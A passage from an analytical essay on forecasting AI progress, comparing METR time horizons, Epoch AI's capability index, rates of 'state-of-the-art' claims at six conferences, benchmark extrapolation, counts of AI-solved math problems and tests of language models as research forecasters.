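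The method is weakest on long tasks. In January, METR (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the earlier task set, points out that only 14 tasks in that set took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. Their topics were public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems, even by accident.

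The horizon also depends heavily on the type of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

By May 2026 the best models were also becoming too capable for this measure. That month METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The ECI is therefore the better source for the latest values.

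### Current values and the acceleration of 2024

The table shows selected record-holders from data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026. The two models that fix the scale have no interval.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | – |
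| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Of the models in the data, none released over the following two months beat Claude Fable 5. If the recent trend continued, the record would be about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 165 to 175.

The record grew by about 6 points a year among models without step-by-step reasoning. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, it has grown by about 14 points a year. The trend line for reasoning models also started almost five points above the line for non-reasoning models.

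Other methods also give an acceleration, but its size and date differ. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The index in that analysis went back to December 2021, with high uncertainty before 2023. Epoch AI also estimated that growth in METR's horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. In METR's own figures, for models released up to late 2025, the estimated acceleration depends greatly on the tasks and the period.

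| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, current tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The earliest models have no results on the current tasks, so METR used the old estimates for those models in the first row. At a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon becomes about 3.6 times as long in a year, and at 89 days about 17 times as long. METR published these figures before it corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the exact values have since changed.

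Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed none. WeirdML allows models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that may differ from those developers train them for. It also had little data from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in other kinds of work.

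Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the pace of progress roughly doubled or more, and a claim count should detect such a change if claim counts track capability.

### State-of-the-art mentions at six conferences

No published study appears to have correlated claim rates with a capability index, but Oh's counts allow a rough comparison. They show how many accepted papers have "state-of-the-art" or a variant in the abstract at six major conferences: ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS (machine learning), AAAI (AI in general), CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing).

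| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 22.3% | 21.2% | 20.7% | 21.7% | 23.4% |
| ICLR | 28.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.4% |
| NeurIPS | 25.0% | 24.7% | 25.0% | 25.1% | 27.7% |
| AAAI | 36.8% | 39.0% | 38.7% | 40.0% | 36.4% |
| CVPR | 53.3% | 51.8% | 46.2% | 42.2% | 41.2% |
| ACL | 32.7% | 30.1% | 27.8% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| All six | 33.4% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.0% | 29.0% |
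| Abstracts with the phrase | 2,863 | 3,090 | 3,812 | 4,678 | 5,974 |
| Accepted papers | 8,576 | 9,310 | 12,178 | 15,589 | 20,610 |

The number of abstracts with the phrase more than doubled, but the number of papers grew faster, so the share with the phrase fell. About a third of that fall came from a change in the mix of conferences, as CVPR, where the phrase is most common, grew more slowly than the others. If each conference had kept its 2021 share of all papers, the combined share of abstracts with the phrase would have fallen only to 30.4%.

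The rest of the fall comes almost entirely from CVPR and ACL. In the other four conferences combined, the share was 28.1% in 2021 and between 27.7% and 28.0% in every later year, even though AI changed greatly over that period.

ACL should be the best match for the ECI, which scores language models, yet it had the largest relative fall in claims of any conference. Language technology kept advancing between 2021 and 2025, so the fall probably reflects a change in what ACL papers were about. Once a few companies were building the strongest language models, many academic researchers turned to testing and explaining them, which doesn't produce record results to report.

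A change in the types of paper could explain the whole fall. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the papers that introduce a system mention the state of the art, compared with one in twenty other papers. If system papers dropped from 62% to 33% of the total, ACL's share would fall from 33% to 20% without any change in writing habits.

Papers that test other teams' models probably mention the state of the art more often without claiming to have reached it, so the share of real claims at ACL may have fallen further than the table suggests.

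### The same years on both scales

If yearly levels are compared, claims would seem to rise with capability when measured by count and fall when measured by share. Over the five years, the number of abstracts with the phrase has a correlation of 0.97 with the calendar year, and the share has a correlation of −0.98. Any capability index that rose steadily would have nearly the same two correlations. Both would be significant at the 5% level, since the threshold with five points is 0.88 in either direction. However, the usual significance test assumes independent points, and yearly values on a trend are not independent.

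The claim rate should follow the speed of progress, so the flat share at the four broader conferences before 2024 is not evidence against the tracking view. The acceleration from 6 to 14 points a year is a better test. If the share were proportional to the pace of progress, it would have risen from 28% to about 65%. It was still 28% in the 2025 figures, which rules out a link that strong. A weak link is still possible, because authors would also claim records for other reasons and many of the 2025 papers were too early to reflect the change.

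The 2025 conferences can be split into an early and a late group by submission deadline. Papers for AAAI, ICLR and CVPR were due between August and November 2024, before most researchers could have done much with reasoning models. Papers for ICML, ACL and NeurIPS were due between January and May 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the share fell from 37.1% to 33.3% in the early group and rose from 23.4% to 25.1% in the late group. At NeurIPS, which had the latest deadline, the whole increase since 2021 came between 2024 and 2025.

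The best evidence for the tracking view in Oh's data is that the three late conferences had the three most favourable changes out of six. If the order were random, that would happen one time in 20.

This evidence is still weak. ACL belongs to the favourable half only because its share fell by 0.8 points while CVPR's fell by 1.0. The pattern also emerged from looking through the data, and the conferences could have been divided in other ways. Large changes are common in these series. NeurIPS gained 2.7 points, but five of the other 23 year-to-year changes in the table were larger, all of them falls. AI writing tools were also spreading during those months, and "state-of-the-art reasoning models" had become a natural phrase for the systems that authors tested.

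The 2026 conferences provide a new test because all of their papers were written after the first reasoning models appeared. If the tracking view is right, the shares at AAAI, ICLR and CVPR should have recovered in 2026. If they kept falling, the difference between the groups in 2025 was probably a coincidence.

The choice of capability measure adds another uncertainty. The trend lines imply that progress was faster in 2025 than in most of 2024, but the record rose by 16.5 points during 2024, from GPT-4 to o1, and by 12.4 points during 2025. A researcher using the trend lines would therefore look for a rise in the claim rate in 2025, while one using calendar-year gains would look for a fall. With so few years of data, either could find some support.

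### Earlier turning points

Longer records would help, because AI has had several sudden advances. The table lists five well-known ones and the data available for each.

| Turning point | Capability measure | Share of abstracts with "state-of-the-art" |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: neural networks transform image recognition | Neither ECI nor time horizon | No data |
| 2017: Google researchers introduce the transformer, the design behind modern language models | Neither | No data |
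| 2020: GPT-3 | Time horizon | No data |
| Late 2022: ChatGPT, followed by GPT-4 in March 2023 | Time horizon; uncertain early ECI | Yes |
| Late 2024: reasoning models | Both | One year of data afterwards |

Only the last two allow comparison with Oh's counts. GPT-4 was a large advance, and Epoch AI reports that it then led the index for about a year, longer than any model since. Claude 3 Opus, the first model to pass it, scored just 0.3 points higher. The intervals for both models are several points wide, so the true gain could have been larger, but this is the clearest slow period in the index.

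On the tracking view, the share of claims should have dipped in papers written during the pause, most of which appeared at the 2024 conferences. The combined share fell from 31.3% to 30.0% in 2024, but it had fallen by more in 2023. At the four broader conferences, the share rose slightly in 2024, from 27.7% to 28.0%. ACL's share fell by 7.3 points, as expected on the tracking view for the conference closest to language models, but it didn't recover in 2025, when progress was much faster. A lasting change in the kinds of papers at ACL explains both years more easily.

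The pause also separates ChatGPT's effect on writing from its effect on research. Researchers adopted AI writing tools quickly in 2023 while the frontier hardly moved, so a count that rose in that period more likely reflected the tools than progress in AI. The "state-of-the-art" share at NeurIPS stayed at 25%, even though sensational words there became much more common between 2015 and 2024. The phrase may therefore be less sensitive to AI writing tools than general praise, which would make it the better candidate for a signal.

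For 2012 and 2017, a researcher could count the phrase in older abstracts but would need a different measure of capability. Accuracy on long-running image or translation benchmarks could serve as that measure for those fields, if the researcher allowed for saturation.

### Designing a valid test

A proper test should start with a better count of SOTA claims. A person or a well-checked program would separate real claims from other mentions and label each paper by type, such as a new method, a dataset or an evaluation. Researchers would then calculate the rate of claims within each type and conference, and hold the mix of types and conferences constant. They would date each paper by the month of its first public version, because conferences in the same year can have deadlines nine months apart.

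To remove trends, researchers would then compare yearly changes in the claim rate with changes in the speed of progress, which requires a lot of data. Five years of data give only four yearly changes, and a correlation across four points must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study would need about 29 independent points for an 80% chance of detecting it, and nearly three times as many if it were 0.3.

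Monthly counts seem to solve this problem, since ten years provide 120 of them. But neighbouring months resemble each other, so each adds less than a full point of information. A standard approximation is:

effective number of points = *n* × (1 − *r*₁*r*₂) / (1 + *r*₁*r*₂)

Here *n* is the number of months, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are each series' correlation with its own value a month earlier. If both are 0.8, then 120 months are equivalent to only about 26 independent points.

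Comparing subfields of AI with each other would be more informative than counting claims more often. The recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. If claims follow progress, they should have risen more in papers on those subjects than in papers on subjects such as robot motion planning or film recommendation. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which could provide some of the capability data. Fashions and writing tools that affect all AI authors equally would cancel out. This makes the comparison fairer than one between AI and philosophy or medicine, where authors adopted writing tools at a different rate.

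Even among AI papers, some groups may use AI writing tools more than others, so researchers would estimate each group's use from neutral words (those that don't claim novelty or a breakthrough) and include it in the analysis. They could also repeat the test on papers from before late 2022. If claim counts are linked to measured capability only in later papers, the writing tools probably explain the link.

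The test should also allow for a delay between claims and capability, in either direction. But a researcher who tries five delays has up to a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" link by luck, if the attempts are independent. The researcher should therefore fix the delay in advance, or choose it on one part of the data and check it on another.

The last step is to predict years that were not used to build the model. Epoch AI's report on acceleration is a good template. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, starting with the ECI data up to June 2024, and predicted the later values. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average size of the errors over the following six months, so fitting the past closely was not enough for a curve to score well.

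For claims, the test would compare two forecasts of the next year's progress:

forecast A: next gain = *a* + *c* × latest gain

forecast B: next gain = *a* + *c* × latest gain + *d* × adjusted change in the claim rate

The adjusted change is the raw change minus the change in comparison groups and the estimated effect of AI writing. Forecast A is the baseline to beat, because anyone can read the latest gain from a public chart. If forecast A misses by an average of 4 points a year and forecast B by 3.9, the claims are hardly worth collecting, even if *d* is statistically significant, but they would be very valuable if forecast B missed by 2.

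Both forecasts should use only data that was available on the date of the prediction. That excludes papers a database had not yet indexed and later revisions of the capability index. The revision to Gemini 3 Pro's score was almost a point, which is large compared with yearly gains of 12 to 16 points.

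## Using text evidence in a forecast

A claim count has to beat a baseline forecast that assumes the past trend in a benchmark's scores will continue. This baseline requires no papers and works surprisingly well.

### Extending a benchmark's history

Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% two years ago, 50% last year and 80% this year. A straight line through these scores would reach 110% next year, which is impossible. Forecasters avoid this by working with odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The odds were 1 to 4, then 1 to 1, then 4 to 1, so they quadrupled each year. If they quadruple again, they will reach 16 to 1, which is a score of 94%. Real scores are less regular, so forecasters fit a straight line to the logarithm of the odds and extend it.

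The highest achievable score is often below 100% because the answer key contains errors. If the key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, even a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 90%. The forecaster then divides every score by 90% before calculating the odds, which lowers the prediction for next year from 94% to about 88%.

The forecast also needs a range. Three points that fit a curve perfectly reveal very little about how far the next one might fall from it, so the range should come from the errors of earlier forecasts. Suppose nine out of ten past forecasts for similar benchmarks had odds within a factor of three of the outcome. Odds of 16 to 1 then become a range from about 5 to 1 to 48 to 1, or scores from 84% to 98%. The range of scores extends further down than up because the forecast score is near its ceiling.

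This method fails when the trend changes. A forecaster who extrapolated the Epoch index in early 2024 would have missed the acceleration later that year. Text evidence could therefore help most by providing early signs of such a change.

### How recent forecasts fared

The newest detailed results come from a survey in which 421 people predicted the best AI scores at the end of 2025. Most had worked or studied in AI, and many expected rapid progress. The table is based on Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Where the table gives two starting scores, the second includes OpenAI's o3 model, whose results came out while the survey was open.

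| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change from the later starting scores would have missed by 30.

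The forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Epoch AI suspects, based on the reasons some forecasters gave, that they focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill. The forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, partly because they expected scores to climb quickly to a ceiling near 90%, though the ceiling gave no evidence of when models would reach it.

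The same people were less accurate about the effects of AI. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An accurate benchmark forecast is therefore not enough to predict AI's effect on the economy.

Over a slightly later period, most forecasts underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and those who were slightly too optimistic were mostly company leaders. In March 2025, Todd estimated where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026, and those estimates also proved too low, so extrapolating trends can underestimate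 progress too.

A few forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, which means a year of predicted progress takes about 16 months.

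Experts have not reliably beaten simple methods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts who made predictions in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. On 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, neither outperformed simple algorithms. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, including MMLU.

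In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that AGI forecasting has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods. They recommend watching several imperfect indicators instead of looking for a single decisive one. This recommendation is the best argument for including claim counts in a forecast, but how much weight they deserve depends on their likelihood ratio.

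### Turning a rise in claims into a probability

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% probability that AI progress has accelerated, and then learns that claims have become more common. The rule for updating is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 20% probability of acceleration equals odds of 0.25 (0.2 divided by 0.8). If the rise in claims has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the new odds are 0.30 and the probability is 23%, which would hardly change anyone's plans. With a ratio of 5, the odds become 1.25 and the probability 56%. Both ratios are illustrative.

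To estimate the real ratio, researchers would need many past cases, each covering, for example, one subfield of AI in one year. They would use benchmarks to judge whether progress accelerated in each case. To judge whether claims jumped, they would count the claims and correct for AI writing tools and changes in the mix of papers. The table gives two invented results for 40 such cases.

| | Claims jumped in the 10 cases with acceleration | Claims jumped in the 30 cases without it | Likelihood ratio |
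|---|---|---|---|
| Count A | 6 (60%) | 15 (50%) | 1.2 |
| Count B | 5 (50%) | 3 (10%) | 5 |

Count B misses more accelerations than count A, but it is far more useful because it rarely jumps when progress is not accelerating. Promotional words are more like count A, since their use has increased in fields with and without rapid progress.

Forty cases would still leave a wide margin of error. Even if all the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for count A's ratio runs from about 0.65 to 2.2. The forecaster's probability could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 36%, and the count might be evidence against acceleration.

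A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence several times. If claims rise at six conferences and the forecaster multiplies six ratios of 1.2, the product is about 3 and the probability climbs from 20% to 43%. That would be right only if each conference gave independent evidence. But authors at all six read one another's papers and use the same writing software, so the combined ratio may be barely higher than 1.2. RAND's advice to combine indicators works best when the indicators have different weaknesses.

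The ratio should also measure only what the count adds to known benchmark scores. A forecaster who has already seen the Epoch index accelerate should check whether, in past cases when the index did the same, the claim count still distinguished real accelerations from false alarms. Papers appear months after the models they describe, so by then the count may add almost nothing.

### Scores and test conditions from papers

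A paper's results tables are better evidence than the adjectives in its abstract. A program that reads the tables can record the size of an improvement, which a SOTA claim leaves out. It can then compare a method's score with the scores other teams reported for the same method, as in the graph-learning leaderboard that revealed many outdated comparisons.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) extracted results this way on a large scale, using a language model to read conference papers and record the competing methods, benchmarks and scores. Students then checked the data in four rounds of 400 examples, and the share of wrong labels fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the last. The most common mistake was misjudging whether a higher or lower score was better. For instance, a higher rate of successful attacks is better in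 a paper about attacking AI systems but worse in a paper about defending them.

Comparing scores from different papers is harder, because the teams may have tested under different conditions. Suppose one team reports 85% on a benchmark with a single attempt at each question, and another reports 88% after keeping the best of ten attempts. The second model could easily be the weaker one. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing methods only within the same paper. A forecaster who wants a trend over several years cannot do that, and would need to extract the following for every score:

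- the exact model and the version of the benchmark
- the date of the test
- the number of attempts, and any tools the model could use
- the computing power, and the number of repeated runs
- how the team tuned the competing methods

Many papers omit details such as whether a model's reasoning mode was on, and an extraction program cannot recover them.

Full papers are also more useful than abstracts for forecasting. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which of two research ideas would work better. On 600 test pairs, it was right 42.0% of the time without related papers, 38.8% with their abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of their full texts. The abstracts biased it towards older ideas. Scores could fall below 50% because an answer counted as right only if the model chose the better idea in both orders.

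### Later citations and the growth of concepts

Authors have less reason to praise someone else's work than their own, so the sentences in which later papers cite a method could show whether it held up. "We train our model with the method of X" is evidence that others found it useful, and "we could not reproduce the gains of X" is evidence against it, but a plain citation count includes both equally.

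This evidence arrives slowly. The 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025 in *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) averaged fewer than six citations in their first year. Most of those citations are probably neutral mentions, so a program would have little to analyze until much later. Citing authors also copy one another's mistakes, as they did with the outdated scores in metric learning, and such citations would skew a program's results.

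A related approach tracks ideas instead of papers. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded a programme called FUSE to detect emerging technologies from scientific publications and patents. As part of FUSE, *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Systems* (McKeown, Daumé and colleagues, 2016) predicted which technical terms would become influential, using 3.8 million full papers and 48 million records with only basic data such as titles, authors and citations. Features from the full texts, including how authors used a term in their arguments, predicted impact better than the basic data alone, and combining the two worked best.

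Other researchers build a network that links concepts appearing in the same paper, then predict which new links will form. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2023) organised a competition on such a network, with more than 64,000 concepts from 143,000 AI papers. The most successful entries relied on carefully chosen measurements of the network, such as how many neighbours two concepts share, rather than on a neural network that learned from the raw data.

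These methods predict how much attention a topic will get. If papers on robot hands grow from 1% to 3% of AI research, the topic has become more popular, perhaps because of a breakthrough or because the problem has turned out to be hard. A forecaster would still need test results to tell which.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, tested more specific predictions. Their system read papers on 50 machine-learning topics in two-month batches, updated its notes and proposed hypotheses about what would come next. Another language model then checked each hypothesis against later papers. In 36 of the 50 topics, at least one hypothesis matched a later paper, on average 404 days ahead.

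That success rate is largely due to the number of attempts. The system generated about 17 hypotheses per topic, and only 5.8% of them matched. If every hypothesis had an independent 5.8% chance, about 64% of topics would have at least one match, which is not far from the actual 72%. The system still did better than a model that read all the papers at once, which had a 3.0% success rate. But a match shows only that someone pursued a similar idea, not that the idea improved AI.

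The system predicted best when several recent papers had reached similar conclusions. Hypotheses based on such agreement matched later work 3.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for hypotheses based on contradictory findings. The system did worst on fast-changing uses of language models, where a forecaster would most want an early warning.

### Counting solved problems in mathematics

Text can also help a forecaster decide which achievements matter. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier single-year record was four.

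In this count, the papers supply only the weights. The evidence is that a problem was solved, which does not depend on how the solver describes it. An Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, and the proof would count the same if it had been presented without any claim of novelty or importance.

The likelihood ratio here is enormous. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, so at that rate we would expect at most about half a solution in six months. Chance cannot explain 32 in six months, so something in mathematics changed, and AI is the obvious cause.

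The number of famous math problems AI has solved is better evidence of how capable AI is than of how fast it is improving. If most of these problems are about equally hard for AI, steady progress would produce no solutions for years and then a burst once the best models passed that level of difficulty, much as a benchmark score rises fastest in the middle of its curve. The burst shows that AI can now do research mathematics at the highest level. A forecaster would need problems of widely varying difficulty to show that AI also improved faster in 2026 than in 2025.

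The choice of weights matters too, because a famous problem is not always an important one. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having several language models compare their importance in pairs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a smaller collection that relies on mathematicians' opinions. With either method, the ranking should predate the solutions. A major proof leads to many new papers about the problem, so ranking by all mentions to date would move solved problems up the list and inflate the count.

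The results OpenAI released in October provide a partial check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 results. Ninety of them concern problems in the ProofAtlas top 500, so the model made progress on many important problems by this ranking too. Only 63% of the 372 are full solutions, and 27% settle special cases.

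Both counts also give evidence against the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Counterexamples make up 21% of OpenAI's results. In djbinder's count, they make up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The two counts probably share some results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

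Unlike most lists of successes, OpenAI's release includes the number of attempts. The model produced a result for about 9% of the 4,000 problems. If OpenAI gave the same problems to its next model, the change in that rate would measure progress directly. Rates from different sets of problems are not comparable, so the drop from the 45% reported in an earlier OpenAI announcement does not show that the model got worse.

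Forecasters also need to be careful with dates. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. For some, the change only recorded a solution someone had found years earlier. A forecaster who dated these solutions by the website would overstate how much progress was made in that period.

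### Language models that predict research

A language model can read far more papers than a person, so it might be able to turn the literature into a forecast without relying on any counts. Four sets of tests have measured how well this works, but they used models older than the best current ones.

Ajith and colleagues gave models the earlier papers that had most influenced a future AI paper and asked them to predict its contents by writing a title and abstract. A real forecaster would not know which earlier papers to start from. A separate model then rated the similarity between each prediction and the real paper from 1 to 10. The best system, a version of GPT-5 that could also search the older literature, averaged 5.86. Submitting one of the influential papers as the prediction would have scored 4.31, so the system added only about a point and a half.

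Ajith and colleagues had models generate a full year of imaginary papers, which were less varied and less novel than the real ones. Forecasts from such models would probably miss the unusual work that changes a field's direction.

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests broader judgements with 500 tasks, such as choosing the research direction most likely to gain momentum. Models could use only papers from before a cutoff date. GPT-5.2 without research tools scored 0.619 out of 1 for agreement with what happened later. Research agents, which search the papers in several steps, made predictions easier to trace to their evidence but improved them only modestly. The agents sometimes cited the right papers but drew the wrong conclusion. Many tasks had several acceptable answers, and most covered only the next three to six months, so longer forecasts would be harder.

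A third test covers whether and when an advance will happen, which is closer to what a forecaster of AI progress needs. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built it from 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 chose the right method for achieving an advance from four options 79.2% of the time, against 25% for guessing. But when asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, it was right only 49.1% of the time, less than the 57.0% it would have scored by always answering "no".

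That failure is partly due to how detailed the questions are. Many describe an altered version of a real finding. One asks whether researchers would find a drug effect in mice without the stronger pain relief that the real study reported. A model could estimate the pace of progress in pharmacology very accurately and still get this question wrong.

All six models also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. This resembles the human habit of underestimating AI, but the choice of events explains some of it. Every advance in the test had happened by March 2026, so a prediction could be years too late but not years too early, at least for models with recent training data. A fair test of timing would also include advances that researchers expected but that did not arrive.

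Language models do much better on general questions about world events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Progress that fast makes it risky to assume that newer models would do as badly on scientific forecasts as the tested ones did.

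The most encouraging result comes from a narrower task, predicting which of two AI research ideas will win on more benchmarks. Wen and colleagues found that unmodified models did no better than guessing. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, a system based on GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 29 right (64.4%) and the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). With so few pairs, the size of the system's advantage is uncertain.

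Another weakness of the 77% is that the correct answers came from published papers, whose baselines are often weak, so the system may have learned partly to predict what authors would report. Accuracy was 63.6% on a separate set of 35 unpublished ideas that recruited researchers had tested. These ideas were of a different kind, so weak baselines may not explain the drop, but the lower figure is the safer guide to picking ideas that work.

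The system predicts which idea performs better but not by how much, so even perfect accuracy would not show how fast AI is advancing. A similar system trained to predict the size of the gain would be more useful to a forecaster, provided the gains it was trained on came from independent reruns.
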